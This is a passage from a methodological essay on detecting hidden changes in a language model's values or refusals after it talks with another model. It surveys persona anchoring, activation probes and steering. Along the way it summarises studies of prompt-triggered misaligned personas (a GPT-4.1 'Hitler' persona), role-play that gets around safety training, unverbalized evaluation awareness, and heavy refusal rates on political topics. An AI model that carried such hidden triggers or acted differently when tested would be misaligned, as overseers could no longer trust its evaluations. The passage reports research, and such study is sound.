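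Deleting every dilemma that has even one refusal among its 20 answers would cause a similar bias, because it would remove the dilemmas A is least likely to answer. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) avoids this problem in its survey data by keeping the answers given by the 16.2 per cent of respondents who skipped at least one of ten questions, because deleting those people would remove a non-random group. But in a before-and-after study, if A answers a dilemma only in the first test, keeping that answer means comparing averages over different sets of dilemmas.

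In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) checked how much their results depended on how they treated refusals. They gave models a short biography of the user, asked political survey questions and scored the answers from 1 to 5. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9 per cent of these prompts at the first attempt, and 72 per cent of those about abortion. It refused conservative users 25.5 per cent of the time, liberal users 16.2 per cent and ideologically neutral users 11.9 per cent. The user's politics therefore affected what the model said and also whether it answered at all. A study that dropped refusals without reporting them would miss the effect on whether the model answered.

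After retrying the refused prompts, the researchers compared the answers given to liberal and conservative users. The gap was 0.615 points when they dropped the remaining refusals, 0.579 when they used only questions and user profiles with answers under both ideologies, and 0.551 when they scored refusals as neutral. The answers they obtained only by retrying had a smaller gap, 0.472, which suggests that the prompts Haiku tended to refuse differed somewhat from the rest. Even so, the effect was clear with each method.

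Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also calculated what the gap would be if every missing answer had been as extreme as possible in one direction or the other. The range was −0.045 to 1.146, so the missing answers could in theory have reversed the result. That assumption is extreme, and they reasonably still conclude that Haiku adapts to the user's politics. A claim of no effect would have been harder to defend, because if the observed gap had been zero, a range of the same width would have allowed a gap of about 0.6 in either direction.

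They were stricter with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which they left out of this analysis because matching the questions and profiles lowered its gap from 1.06 to 0.90. The model gave usable ratings for only 59 per cent of the biography prompts, with more missing for conservative users than for liberal ones.

For a percentage score, the width of the worst-case range is the share of refusals in the first test plus the share in the second. To fit inside a margin of three points on either side, the range can be at most six points wide, even with no random error. If A refuses 20 per cent of the second test, as in the table, the range is at least 20 points wide, and adding more dilemmas cannot establish a stalemate without an assumption about the missing answers.

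Pollsters usually assume that people who don't respond resemble similar people who do. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects that this leads pollsters to ignore bias and attend only to random error. It discusses the compromise of assuming a limit on how much the two groups could differ. If the team assumed that A's score on the 40 refused dilemmas was within 20 points of its score on the others, the overall change would lie between −4 and +4 points. That is much narrower than −14 to +6, but the team would have to defend the 20-point limit, which is wrong in this example because the true difference is 50 points.

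The team should also report the refusal rate as a separate result, whatever it assumes about missing views. If A starts refusing a fifth of the dilemmas after meeting B, and its no-contact copy doesn't, then B has changed A's behavior.

### Measuring away from the ceiling

The simplest remedy is to use requests that A refuses only some of the time. A test set with an average refusal rate near the ceiling may already include a few. If A always refuses 490 requests and refuses ten others two times in three, its average is 99.3 per cent. If the log-odds of refusal on those ten fell by one, their refusal rate would drop from 67 to 42 per cent, but the average over all 500 would fall by only half a percentage point. The team would learn more by writing more requests like those ten.

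Researchers who want to use requests on which model A gives mixed answers have to choose them before the main study. If they choose requests on which A gave mixed answers in the first test, some of those mixed answers will be flukes, and A will go back to its usual answer in the second test whether or not it met model B. Choosing the requests in a separate pilot and then running a fresh first test avoids this.

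A more basic limitation is that the borderline requests may concern different matters from the more serious requests that A refuses. B might persuade A to help with a white lie but have no influence on its answer about forged medical notes. Borderline requests can show that A is open to B's arguments in general, but not how far its refusal on a more serious matter has weakened.

Researchers can keep the original topic if they grade answers instead of counting refusals. A judge could score whether A refuses flatly, refuses but sympathises, offers an alternative or gives partial help. These grades can reveal differences that a count would miss, such as the one between Qwen3-8B's usual refusals, which are long and indirect, and the blunt refusals on which Guo and colleagues trained one version of it.

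Free text can also reduce the number of missing answers. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave no rating, it had usually written an overview of the issue instead. In the parts of Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' study that allowed free text, every response from every model received a score from at least one judge. But the judges often disagreed. For the three closed-source models, any two judges agreed on which side a response took, or that it was neutral, only 40 to 58 per cent of the time. Different wording reversed those models' position on 1.2 per cent of question pairs when scored by the median of three judges, and on 11.3 per cent when scored by one judge alone. A judge may also score an evasive overview as neutral, which brings back the problem of scoring refusals as neutral.

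Graded scores can also have ceilings, which censored regression, also called the Tobit model, is designed to handle. It treats a score of 10 out of 10 as 10 or more on an underlying scale that continues past the top. Suppose A's underlying scores have a standard deviation of two points and their average falls from 12 to 11. The average recorded score falls only from 9.8 to 9.6, while the share of answers at the maximum drops from 84 to 69 per cent. Censored regression uses that share and the spread of the scores below 10 to estimate the full one-point fall.

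The estimate depends on an assumed distribution for the scores beyond the ceiling, which can't be observed. If the underlying scores aren't normally distributed, the estimate could be far off, and the error would be hard to detect from the data near the ceiling. The method also needs graded scores, including some below the maximum, so it doesn't work for 500 identical refusals or a simple count of refusals.

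Item response theory, which test designers developed for exams, handles yes-or-no answers directly. It gives each request its own curve:

probability of refusal = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's general tendency to refuse, b is the value of θ at which a model refuses this request half the time, and a is how steeply refusal rises with θ. The information one answer gives about θ is a² × p(1 − p), where p is the probability of refusal. When a = 1, this is 0.25 at 50 per cent, 0.21 at 70 per cent and 0.0066 at 99.3 per cent. So 2,000 answers to requests that A refuses 99.3 per cent of the time give about as much information about θ as 53 answers to requests it refuses half the time.

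This lets the team choose requests with mid-range refusal rates for each model and still compare A and B on one scale, even if the requests differ. Fitting the curves takes data from many models, or many versions of one, because A and B alone can't show how steeply the refusal rate for each request changes with a model's underlying tendency to refuse. The method also assumes that a single tendency underlies all the answers. Refusal training may undermine that assumption if it makes some refusals nearly automatic while others still depend on the circumstances. The team could test whether curves fitted to mild requests predict refusal rates on serious ones, but that would again require thousands of answers near the ceiling.

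Of these methods, using middle-range requests is the best starting point because it requires the fewest assumptions. Researchers who can read the probability a model gives to refusing can also track the log-odds of refusal without waiting for rare exceptions.

### If only behaviour matters

A developer might object that A refused nearly every request both before and after it met B, and that a change in log-odds doesn't matter in practice if users never see a difference.

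This is a fair point if the claim is about those requests alone. A developer who has set a maximum rate of compliance, and shown with enough data that A stays below it, doesn't need to know A's underlying tendency. But "nearly every" can hide a difference that users see. In a million requests for forged notes, a fall in refusals from 99.3 to 98.2 per cent raises the number that A grants from about 6,700 to about 18,000. A five-point margin was too wide to show this change in behaviour.

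The objection is stronger if A never complies. A hidden change then matters only if A later meets further pressure or different requests. Further pressure could have much larger effects than the first exchange did. If each of five exchanges lowered A's log-odds of refusing by one unit and the changes lasted, its refusal rate would fall from 99.3 per cent to 98.2, 95.3, 88.1, 73.1 and finally 50 per cent. The fifth exchange would lower the rate by 23 points, although it changed the log-odds no more than the first. The team would need evidence that the changes last and add up.

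Behavior on different requests is a more immediate concern, because a claim of stalemate covers it too. In the study by Wu and colleagues, the trained models looked unchanged if judged only by their refusals, but some of them had become several times as likely to say "I don't know" to questions they could answer.

The developer can keep the objection by narrowing the claim. If A complies with nine of 500 requests after interacting with B, the data support the claim that A still refuses at least 96 per cent of such requests, but not that B had no effect on A.

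## Personas that hold answers in place

Training can make refusals almost automatic, and a persona can have a similar effect on a model's opinions. Suppose model A scores 70 per cent for honesty while its system prompt tells it to act as a blunt editor who believes writers deserve the truth. If A still scores 70 after it meets model B, the prompt may have kept the score there. Persona anchoring occurs when an assigned role like this one, or a default character from training, keeps a model's answers from changing.

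### A role in the prompt and a trained character

An assigned role can keep answers constant because software usually sends the system prompt with every request. A's context still contains the description of the blunt editor each time A answers, however much B writes. A prompt can also discourage change directly, as in the deadlock preprint, where Gemini's characters had instructions to be uncompromising.

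A language model first learns to continue all kinds of text, which lets it imitate many characters. Developers then train it to answer as one of them, usually a helpful assistant. This training changes the model's weights, so the character is present even without a system prompt.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this default character inside three open-weight models. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it writes. They subtracted the model's average activations in the roles from its average in normal replies, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. Pushing a model's activations away from the assistant end made it more likely to take on other identities. The researchers conclude that training only "loosely tethers" models to the default character.

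If a team deletes the blunt editor persona from the prompt, A goes back to its trained character, which may also keep its answers from changing. To weaken the trained character, the team would have to give A another role, alter its activations or train it further.

### Why an anchored model may not move

Three hypotheses could explain why model A keeps its persona and its score after interacting with model B. The persona may match A's disposition, so that even without it A would favour honesty just as often and B's arguments wouldn't change that. B may have influenced A while the persona keeps A's answers the same. Or the persona may have prevented B's arguments from influencing A, when they would have done so without it.

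The hypotheses predict different results when researchers change the persona. In the table, a gap means a difference between the copy of A that met B and a no-contact copy that had the same persona as that copy at every stage.

| Change to the persona or the test | Persona matches disposition | Persona masks a change | Persona blocked the arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the persona before the exchange | No gap | Gap | Gap |
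| Remove it after the exchange | No gap | Gap | No gap |
| Weaken it after the exchange | No gap | Gap that grows as the persona weakens | No gap |
| Replace it after the exchange | No gap | Gap under at least some new roles | No gap |
| Keep it, but test unrelated tasks | No gap | Perhaps a gap where the role gives no guidance | No gap |

Removing the persona after the exchange can reveal a change in A that the persona was hiding, but it can't show whether the persona matches A's own disposition or blocked B's influence. To tell these apart, the team also has to run the exchange between A and B without the persona.

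Unrelated tasks are useful because a role covers only some of what a model does. In *Persuasion Propagation*, researchers persuaded agents with fixed persona descriptions in their system prompts about one topic, then gave them web research on an unrelated one. The research took 56 per cent longer and covered 16.3 per cent more websites than in baseline runs with no earlier exchange, so part of the increase may come from having had any conversation at all. How easily an agent changed its stance did not reliably predict how much its research changed. A's constant stance would therefore be weak evidence that B had no effect on A's other work.

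### Crossing persona strength with contact

The simplest design that varies both the persona and the contact has four groups. Two copies of A act as the blunt editor throughout, and two have no assigned role. One copy of each kind meets B, and the other reads a neutral text of about the same length. Suppose they score as follows on the second test.

| | No contact | Contact with B | Effect of B |
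|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt editor throughout | 70% | 70% | 0 points |
| No assigned role | 55% | 45% | −10 points |

Contact with B lowers A's score by 10 points when A has no role but doesn't change it when A is the blunt editor, so the flat result in the top row depends on the role. The role also raises A's score by 15 points without contact, which is evidence that the persona doesn't merely match A's disposition.

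With 200 dilemmas and ten answers to each, the ten-point difference between the two effects has a standard error of about 2.1 points, and the minimum detectable difference is about 6 points.

The team also needs to check that the role hasn't moved A so close to 100 per cent that it would seem to protect A even if B's influence were unchanged. That isn't a problem here. Without the role, B lowers A's log-odds by 0.40, and the same fall would take the blunt editor from 70 per cent to 61, a drop this study could easily detect.

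To distinguish masking from blocking, the team adds two more groups that play the blunt editor, one during the exchange with B and the other during the neutral reading. The team removes the role from both groups before the second test. If the group that met B scores 45 and the other scores 55, the role was masking B's effect. If both score 55, the role blocked B's arguments, but showing that the groups don't differ requires an equivalence test.

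Existing studies contain parts of this design. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) has agents with assigned personas debate moral questions. It includes a baseline in which the model gives its direct judgement without a persona, which corresponds to the 55 in the table. It has no group that debates without personas, so it can't show how much the personas changed the effect of debate.

Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, wrote a belief into each agent's prompt, told the agent how open-minded it was on a five-level scale, and showed it a counter-argument about an ethical case. In all three models tested, agents changed their beliefs more often when told they were more open-minded. This may partly be role-play, since an agent told that it is very open-minded has a reason to report a change regardless of the argument. A team that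 wants a weaker version of the blunt editor would do better to shorten the description than to add "be open-minded", which is close to telling the agent to change its answer.

With an open-weight model, researchers could vary the strength of the trained character instead. Lu and colleagues developed a method called activation capping, which stops a model's activations from moving too far from the assistant end of the axis. On prompts that used role-play to get around safety training, it cut harmful responses by nearly 60 per cent without lowering performance on the benchmarks they used. Researchers could keep the prompt the same and run A's exchanges with B under the cap and then without it. Comparing the results would show how far the trained character protects A.

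### Removing a persona changes answers by itself

In the invented example, suppose the role completely blocked B's influence on A. The copy that met B scores 70 as the blunt editor and 55 once the role is removed. The no-contact copy also falls from 70 to 55, so the whole drop comes from removing the role. Without that control, a team might conclude that B had moved A by 15 points and the role had hidden the change. If the copy that met B had fallen to 45, removing the role would still account for 15 of the 25 points.

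Removing a persona can greatly change an agent's behavior. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated an agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5. The software sent the persona only with the first turn of each session, although the conversation history stayed in place. After a series of automated check-ins, the agent began treating Paul as someone else and said it couldn't message its user.

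Fraile Navarro then ran the agent both ways and found such a failure in none of the 20 sessions with the persona in every request, but in 37 of the 40 where the software sent it only once. Increasing the number of check-ins from one to 15 did not make failure more likely, and restoring the persona within a conversation brought Paul back in all five sessions that tested this. The conversation history also mattered, since none of 20 sessions failed in this way when a conversation full of references to Paul came before the turn without the persona.

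An agent could lose its persona without the loss showing in ordinary conversation. All ten agents without the persona seemed to respond normally when a message did not address them as Paul, but identified themselves as Claude when asked directly who they were. The experiments cover one model in one software setup and measure identity, not values. But they show that a team can't tell from an ordinary transcript whether a role is still in force, so it should save the system prompt sent with each request. Removing a persona may also leave other instructions in place. In these experiments, the software's own prompt of about 27,000 characters remained.

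Comparing prompts before and after training can also serve as a control. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) trained a model on risky advice under a special system prompt, then tested it with a default prompt and three prompts that resembled the special one. All three produced a higher rate of misaligned answers than the default prompt did. Before that training, the rate was the same under all four prompts, so the change of prompt alone can't explain the rise.

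Even with a no-contact control, a removal test is hard to interpret if A can still see the transcript. Once the role is gone, A processes B's arguments without it, and they may affect A in a way they didn't during the exchange. A score of 45 would then look like a change the role had masked, even if the role had kept B's arguments from affecting A until it was removed.

If A has no memory, only the transcript of the exchange remains, and the team may be unable to tell masking from blocking unless A saves notes on how it intends to handle such dilemmas. The team would then delete the transcript, keep the notes, remove the role, and compare A with a copy that also saved notes but had no contact with B. A difference between them would show that B influenced what A wrote while in the role, provided the notes don't only repeat B's arguments.

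### How firmly personas hold

In *Can LLM Agents Maintain a Persona in Discourse?*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) gave two agents high or low settings on five personality traits and had them debate 100 topics. The system prompt told both agents to maintain their traits throughout. The researchers checked whether each agent's language matched its assigned traits using LIWC-22, the same word-counting software as in the deadlock preprint. GPT-4o's language matched its agreeableness setting 68 and 65 per cent of the time with two partners, but 52 per cent with a DeepSeek model. If high and low settings were equally common, guessing would be right half the time.

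Bhandari and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may express its personality differently with different partners, as people do. But the DeepSeek model also struggled to follow instructions and wrote turns of uneven length, so GPT-4o may have been reacting to odd text. The measure is also weak, since the agents' language matched their openness settings at most 51 per cent of the time, and the models judging the conversations barely agreed about extraversion. The researchers assessed each conversation as a whole, so we can't tell from their results whether an agent changed during it. The results do suggest that giving an agent a role in the system prompt doesn't guarantee that its language will match. Similarly, fewer than half of Atif and colleagues' agents expressed their assigned values at the start.

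*I Know, but I Don't Know!* (Koo, Kim and Lim, 2026) tested what models do when a user contradicts the system prompt. The persona in the prompt describes the user, not the model. For example, the prompt says the user likes playing with dolls, and the user says the opposite. Scores run from 0, if the model always goes along with the user, to 1, if it always keeps to the prompt. When the user sent a single message, ChatGPT scored 0.18, Mistral 0.34, Llama 3.1 0.49 and Claude 3.5 0.52. Even with earlier conversation in the context, no model scored above 0.56.

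A model that believes the user here is probably behaving sensibly, since people know whether they like dolls. The prompt also said only that the model "can refer" to the profile. A might keep to an explicit instruction to be a blunt editor more reliably when B contradicts it, because B has no special authority over who A is. All four models kept to the prompt more often when the user's contradiction was phrased as a question. That result may still carry over, so B's phrasing could affect how reliably A keeps to its role.

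Trained characters seem harder to dislodge than prompted ones. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three small open-weight models to adopt 11 characters, such as sarcastic, loving or poetic. They compared these with models that were only prompted to adopt the same characters, and told both kinds to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. They then used a classifier to predict the character from each reply. The prompted models often went back to sounding like a generic assistant, while the trained ones mostly stayed in character.

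Another of their tests more closely resembles contact with a different model. The original model, before any character training, wrote the first reply in a conversation. The user then wrote "Tell me more", and the trained model had to continue. The classifier's F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was between 0.86 and 0.95, so the earlier reply rarely pulled the trained model out of character.

Maiya and colleagues note that their training changes a model's style more than the content of its replies. When asked where to buy steroids, the original model and its caring, sarcastic and poetic versions all declined, each in its own style. A poetic model could also switch from recommending honesty to recommending tact and still sound poetic. A stable character is therefore poor evidence of stable values, which need to be measured separately.

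The trained default also holds better in some conversations than others. In conversations of up to 15 turns with no system prompt, Lu and colleagues found that models stayed close to the assistant end of the axis when they helped with coding and writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The user's latest message predicted 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in a model's position on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply.

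This could affect tests that follow an exchange. If B's messages draw A away from its default character, a multiple-choice question may bring it straight back, because short, well-defined tasks tend to produce assistant-like replies. The team could check this by asking some of its questions in the same style as B's messages. The axis can't show whether A's values changed, since A could favour either honesty or tact and be equally assistant-like.

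### Why some studies find drift

Several studies report that personas fade during conversation. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites one in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself, and another in which instructions that encouraged debate made personas less stable. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that in long dialogues, models with assigned personas drifted back toward how they behave without one, but less so when the dialogue was about the persona. A blunt editor persona should therefore anchor answers more in a short debate about honesty than in a long session of unrelated work.

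The way software labels the conversation can also affect whether agents keep their roles. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) studied pairs of agents that tended to lose their roles or echo each other. Each agent usually received the history as a single running text, in which it could mistake its partner's turns for its own. Luo and Laban relabelled every turn as "self" or "partner" from the point of view of the agent about to reply, without changing the words or their order. Drift fell substantially, and human reviewers found no echoing. A team that labels turns badly could mistake this role confusion for persuasion by B.

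*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes three possible causes of drift: the system prompt loses influence as the conversation grows, the model returns to its default patterns, and sycophancy pulls it toward its partner. Only sycophancy involves B's position. In the invented example, A scores 70 as the blunt editor and 55 without the role, and B scores 40. If A falls from 70 to 60, it may be giving way to B or losing its role, since either would lower its score. To show how much of the fall would have happened anyway, a no-contact copy would need the same role and a neutral conversation of the same length.

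### If the persona is always present

A developer could argue that these distinctions don't matter, because every user meets A as the blunt editor. If A's answers stay the same in that role, the stalemate is real, even if A might answer differently without it.

That is right for a claim about this deployment, if the team has tested A with the same prompt and in conversations as long as the real ones. The claim also depends on the prompt staying in place. Fraile Navarro's agent accidentally lost its persona because of how the software resumed sessions.

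The argument fails when the developer makes a claim about model A under other prompts. Other customers may use the same model as a nurse's assistant or a gentle tutor, and a flat score for the blunt editor is weak evidence of how A behaves in those roles. In the example, B moves A by ten points when A has no assigned role.

Training can change a model in ways that appear under one prompt but not another. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data meant to give it a Hitler persona, using a system prompt that told it to adopt unexpected characters when role-playing. In nine of ten training runs, the persona did not appear when they tested the model without a system prompt, but some other system prompts brought it out nearly 100 per cent of the time. When they trained the model without the role-playing prompt, it identified as Hitler 31 per cent of the time.

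*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports a similar result for models trained to write insecure code under a prompt that called them malicious and evil. The models behaved well under default prompts, but "You are evil" easily brought out broader misbehaviour. That prompt might also affect a model without this training. The result for "You write secure code" is stronger evidence, because that prompt also brought out some misbehaviour and contains no instruction to misbehave.

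These experiments changed the models' weights, so they are relevant only if A's developer later trains A on its exchanges with B. If the developer then tests the new version only as the blunt editor, it could miss a change that appears under other prompts. The developer should test the old and new versions with no system prompt, with several different roles, and with prompts like the one A had during the exchanges.

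## Looking for change beneath unchanged answers

Changing the prompt can reveal a shift hidden by a persona. A team can also keep the same prompt and measure more than the model's chosen answer. Anyone who can query a model can sample its answers repeatedly. Some providers also report the probability of each possible word, and a team with the model's weights can examine its activations.

### Repeated sampling

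Repeated sampling can reveal a shift in a model's answers even when its most probable answer stays the same. Suppose model A recommends honesty on one dilemma 90 per cent of the time before it meets model B and 60 per cent of the time afterwards. Detecting that fall on a single dilemma with 80 per cent power takes 29 answers before the meeting and 29 after, but ten per dilemma are enough each time if researchers average over many dilemmas.

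Recording only the majority of the ten answers would lose most of this information. If the true rate of answers favouring honesty were 60 per cent, there would still be an 83 per cent chance that at least five of the ten favoured it.

Both tests also need the same settings. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compared models' answers to the World Values Survey with those of people in five countries. The measured similarity depended significantly on whether the answers were sampled or the most probable one was taken, and on whether the model reasoned before answering.

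### Token probabilities

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If A answers with a single letter and the provider reports token probabilities, the team can read the 0.90 and the 0.60 directly. A's log-odds for honesty fell from 2.20 to 0.41.

The team can also track such a change through a conversation. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026), a model selected a target from a numbered list and then held a dialogue about it. After each turn, the researchers copied the history into a separate context, asked for the target's number and read the probabilities of the digits. Using a separate context kept the question from influencing later turns. The researchers summarised each change as a KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and would be 0.31 for A's fall from 90 to 60 per cent. For A and B, the change in log-odds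 is more useful because it also shows the direction.

Not every provider reveals these probabilities. *MORABLES* (2025) could get them for GPT-4o's 20 most likely tokens, but not for Claude 3.5, Gemini Flash 2.0 or the reasoning models it tested.

The probabilities may also disagree with what a model writes. *My Answer is C* (2024) found such mismatches on opinion questions. A model may begin its reply with "Well" or "I" instead of an option letter, and the letters' probabilities then describe answers it was unlikely to give. *Look at the Text* (2024) scored the same models both ways on a multiple-choice knowledge test. Gemma-7B got 30.2 per cent right by its first token and 50.8 per cent by its written answer, while a Mistral model scored 53.2 and 53.6 per cent. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) compared one OLMo model's token probabilities with 100 sampled answers to each opinion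 question and found close agreement.

Since agreement varies so much between models, the team should check it for A on a few dozen dilemmas, both before and after the exchange. Contact with B could change how A begins its replies. If A starts replying with "It depends", the ratio between the two letters' probabilities might stay the same while the written answers shift. Reporting the total probability of the two letters would reveal this.

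Asking A to state its own probabilities is not a substitute for measuring its token probabilities, because the two can favour different answers to the same opinion question. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) examines such cases.

### Reading a trait from activations

At each layer of a model, a token's activations form a list of several thousand numbers. Researchers can treat this list as a point in space and look for a direction in which the points move when the model expresses a trait. *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) introduced an automated way to find these directions. The method starts from a description of the trait in ordinary language and takes the difference between the average activations of two groups of replies (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

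Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, applied it to altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B:

1. They described altruism and had another model write 50 moral dilemmas.
2. They put each dilemma to Qwen with five instructions that encouraged altruism and five that discouraged it.
3. A judge model rated the replies from 0 to 100, and they kept the pairs in which the altruistic reply scored at least 50 and the other scored less.
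4. They averaged the activations over each reply and subtracted the second group's average from the first's.

The result is the persona vector v. To score a new reply, researchers multiply its average activations a by v, number by number, and add up the products:

score = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

This is the reply's projection onto the vector. If activations had only two numbers, and A's honesty-first replies averaged (3, 1) and its tact-first replies (1, 2), the vector would be their difference, (2, −1). A reply at (2, 1) would score 3, and one at (1.5, 1.2) would score 1.8, which is closer to tact.

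Linear probing is a similar method, but researchers fit a set of weights where they would otherwise subtract averages. The weights predict a label, such as which value a text expresses, from the activations.

These scores are continuous, so they could reveal a shift too small to change any answer. But *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) cautions that a persona vector summarises a model's representations and does not fully explain the mechanism behind the model's behaviour.

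### New text changes activations too

After the exchange, A's context contains several pages about kindness. Any new text changes a model's activations, so a difference in the projection may reflect what A has just read instead of a change in what it tends to choose.

What the direction represents can also change during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. They then replayed a conversation in which the model appears to endorse the spiritual power of chakras. The probe began classifying false answers about chakras as factual and true ones as non-factual, but its results for basic science questions hardly changed.

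The researchers presented that conversation as Gemma's own, though Gemma had not written it. A real conversation with Gemma on another topic had a similar effect, while science-fiction stories had much weaker effects. When the researchers replayed an argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the factuality scores swung back and forth with the side the model was playing. Lampinen and colleagues think this fits role-play better than a change of belief.

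The answers changed as well, so these are not examples of a hidden shift. Gemma answered 77.8 per cent of the chakra questions correctly without the conversation and none with it. But the swings between roles show that a single reading after an exchange may reveal little about what A will do later.

### Three controls

Having the no-contact copy of A read a closely matched conversation can answer much of this objection. The conversation would cover the same dilemmas, and the partner in it would mention honesty and kindness as often as B does but favour neither. A story or an essay would be a poor match because stories affected Gemma only weakly.

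The team also has to show that the direction predicts behaviour that wasn't used to build it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested directions meant to detect whether a model had recognised a test. Each direction's score was how often it ranked a positive case above a negative one, so guessing would score 0.5. One direction scored 0.93 on one benchmark, but its median over four benchmarks was 0.49. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) checked its probes on types of statement left out of their training before applying them to other versions of a model. For A, the held-out dilemmas should include some that follow long conversations, because the team will use the direction there.

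A probe can also predict behaviour from the wording of the input alone. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) tested whether models can predict which of two conflicting beliefs about something will dominate. Probes that saw only the model's initial embeddings of the names, before any processing of context, did at least as well as the models. A team could train a similar probe on the words of the dilemmas and transcripts. If it predicts A's choices as well as a probe trained on the activations, the activations add nothing to the prediction.

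A direction that predicts a model's choices may not influence them. Researchers test for influence by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction's vector to the model's activations while it writes. When Sun and Zhang had Qwen divide $100 between itself and another player, it gave away $15 on average without steering and up to $55 when steered toward altruism, so the direction does affect that choice.

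This test should score choices as well as tone. In a game about compensating someone for a past loss, stronger steering tripled the judge's altruism ratings, but the amount offered rose by only half. Steering Qwen with a forgiveness vector made its language more forgiving but some of its choices less so. The test also has to take place after the exchange, because Lampinen and colleagues found that the same steering could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. The team should also compare the results with those from a random steering vector of equal length, because any strong steering can disrupt a model's answers.

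### Insensitive internal measures

An internal measure can miss a change for the same reasons a questionnaire can. Sun and Zhang found that instructing Qwen to be selfish gave about the same projections onto their altruism vector as giving it no instruction. Either Qwen was selfish by default, or the vector registers increases in altruism but not decreases. An honesty vector with the same weakness would show no change while B persuaded A to put tact ahead of honesty, even if it had registered the change in every test that made A more honest.

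Some directions can't be built from the model being studied. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) made persona vectors for 53 traits in two open-weight models. gpt-oss-20b refused to write the evil replies that the method needs, so they had to use a vector from a version with further training.

Steering tests can also hit a ceiling. Zeng and colleagues call a trait natural if a model already scores at least 70 out of 100 for it and steering adds no more than ten points. All nine task-related traits, such as being resourceful or ethical, met this definition in both models. They conclude that steering acts on departures from a model's defaults and not on the defaults themselves. But a trait that starts at 95 can gain at most five points, however strongly the steering direction affects it. Similarly, *PERSONA* (2026) reports that steering changed questionnaire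 scores almost linearly for every vector except "dependable", and suggests that training had already pushed conscientiousness close to its limit. If A is strongly honest by default, the team should steer it toward tact, where the score has room to move.

### Internal measures in conversations between models

No 2026 study appears to have tracked an internal measure of values in both members of a pair of models with different values. *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) came closest. In that study, a Gemma 4 model played a user and talked for ten turns with one of three assistant models about decisions such as leaving a stable job. Instructions or steering pushed the two models toward the same value or opposing ones, and a probe tracked the assistant's activations. The study did not measure the model playing the user, whose values came from a prompt instead of training.

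The probe compared self-direction with security, and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) with power. Without instructions, all three assistants leaned toward self-direction and universalism. When the two sides pushed in opposite directions, the assistant's average score stayed on the side of its original leaning in 39 of 48 cases. Liscio and colleagues conclude that a model's existing bias usually decides which side prevails.

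Even so, the assistants' scores could change during a conversation. In one condition, a prompt encouraged Qwen3-14B to favour self-direction while the user pressed for security. Its score dropped from 2.10 in the first turn to between 0.1 and 0.4 in later turns, but its average remained positive, so this condition counts among the 39.

Scores also drifted when neither side had a value to promote. This condition serves as a baseline, like the matched text, and subtracting its drift changes the results considerably.

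| Qwen3-14B, by what the user promoted | Drift over the conversation | Drift with no value promoted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power over universalism | +0.39 | +0.97 | −0.58 |
| Security over self-direction | −1.18 | −0.87 | −0.31 |

Positive numbers mean drift toward universalism or self-direction. In the first row, the assistant seems to move away from what the user wanted, but it moved further without any pressure, so the user's effect was toward power. In the second row, about three quarters of the fall happened without pressure. Both differences are rough estimates because each pair of values had five scenarios.

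The probe is moderately accurate, and Liscio and colleagues did not validate it against human judgements. For Qwen, the rank correlation between its scores and the labels was 0.76 for security but only 0.24 for power, so an unchanged power score would be weak evidence that nothing had changed. The main results also include no separate score for the assistants' recommendations, so they can't show whether the assistants changed internally while their advice stayed the same.

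### Internal change on safe and unsafe prompts

Training can leave internal traces as well. In *MENTIS*, Saha, Raina and colleagues (2026) compared four pairs of models with seven or eight billion parameters. One model in each pair had learned to follow instructions, and the other had also gone through preference training, which rewards the kinds of answer people prefer. The study compared models before and after preference training, so it did not measure change during a conversation.

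Saha and colleagues measured torsion, which is how much a model's internal directions turn from one layer to the next. In all four pairs, torsion changed 1.4 to 1.7 times as much on safe prompts as on unsafe ones. If preference training mainly taught models to refuse, unsafe prompts should have shown the larger change. They suggest that refusals may follow a fairly fixed route through the model, while helpful answers require broader adjustment.

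The changes in torsion were between 0.002 and 0.008, from a starting level of about 0.98. The researchers caution that the results are correlational, so they don't establish that these changes affect behaviour. Many prompts also share templates or concepts, so they are not fully independent. As a control, the researchers compared a model with itself and found a difference below 0.0001. That rules out numerical error, but it doesn't show that preference training changes torsion more than other training would.

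If A's developer later trains A on its exchanges with B, the finding is a reason to compare A before and after training on ordinary requests as well as on those A refuses. The finding doesn't provide a measure of honesty or kindness.

### Three combinations of results

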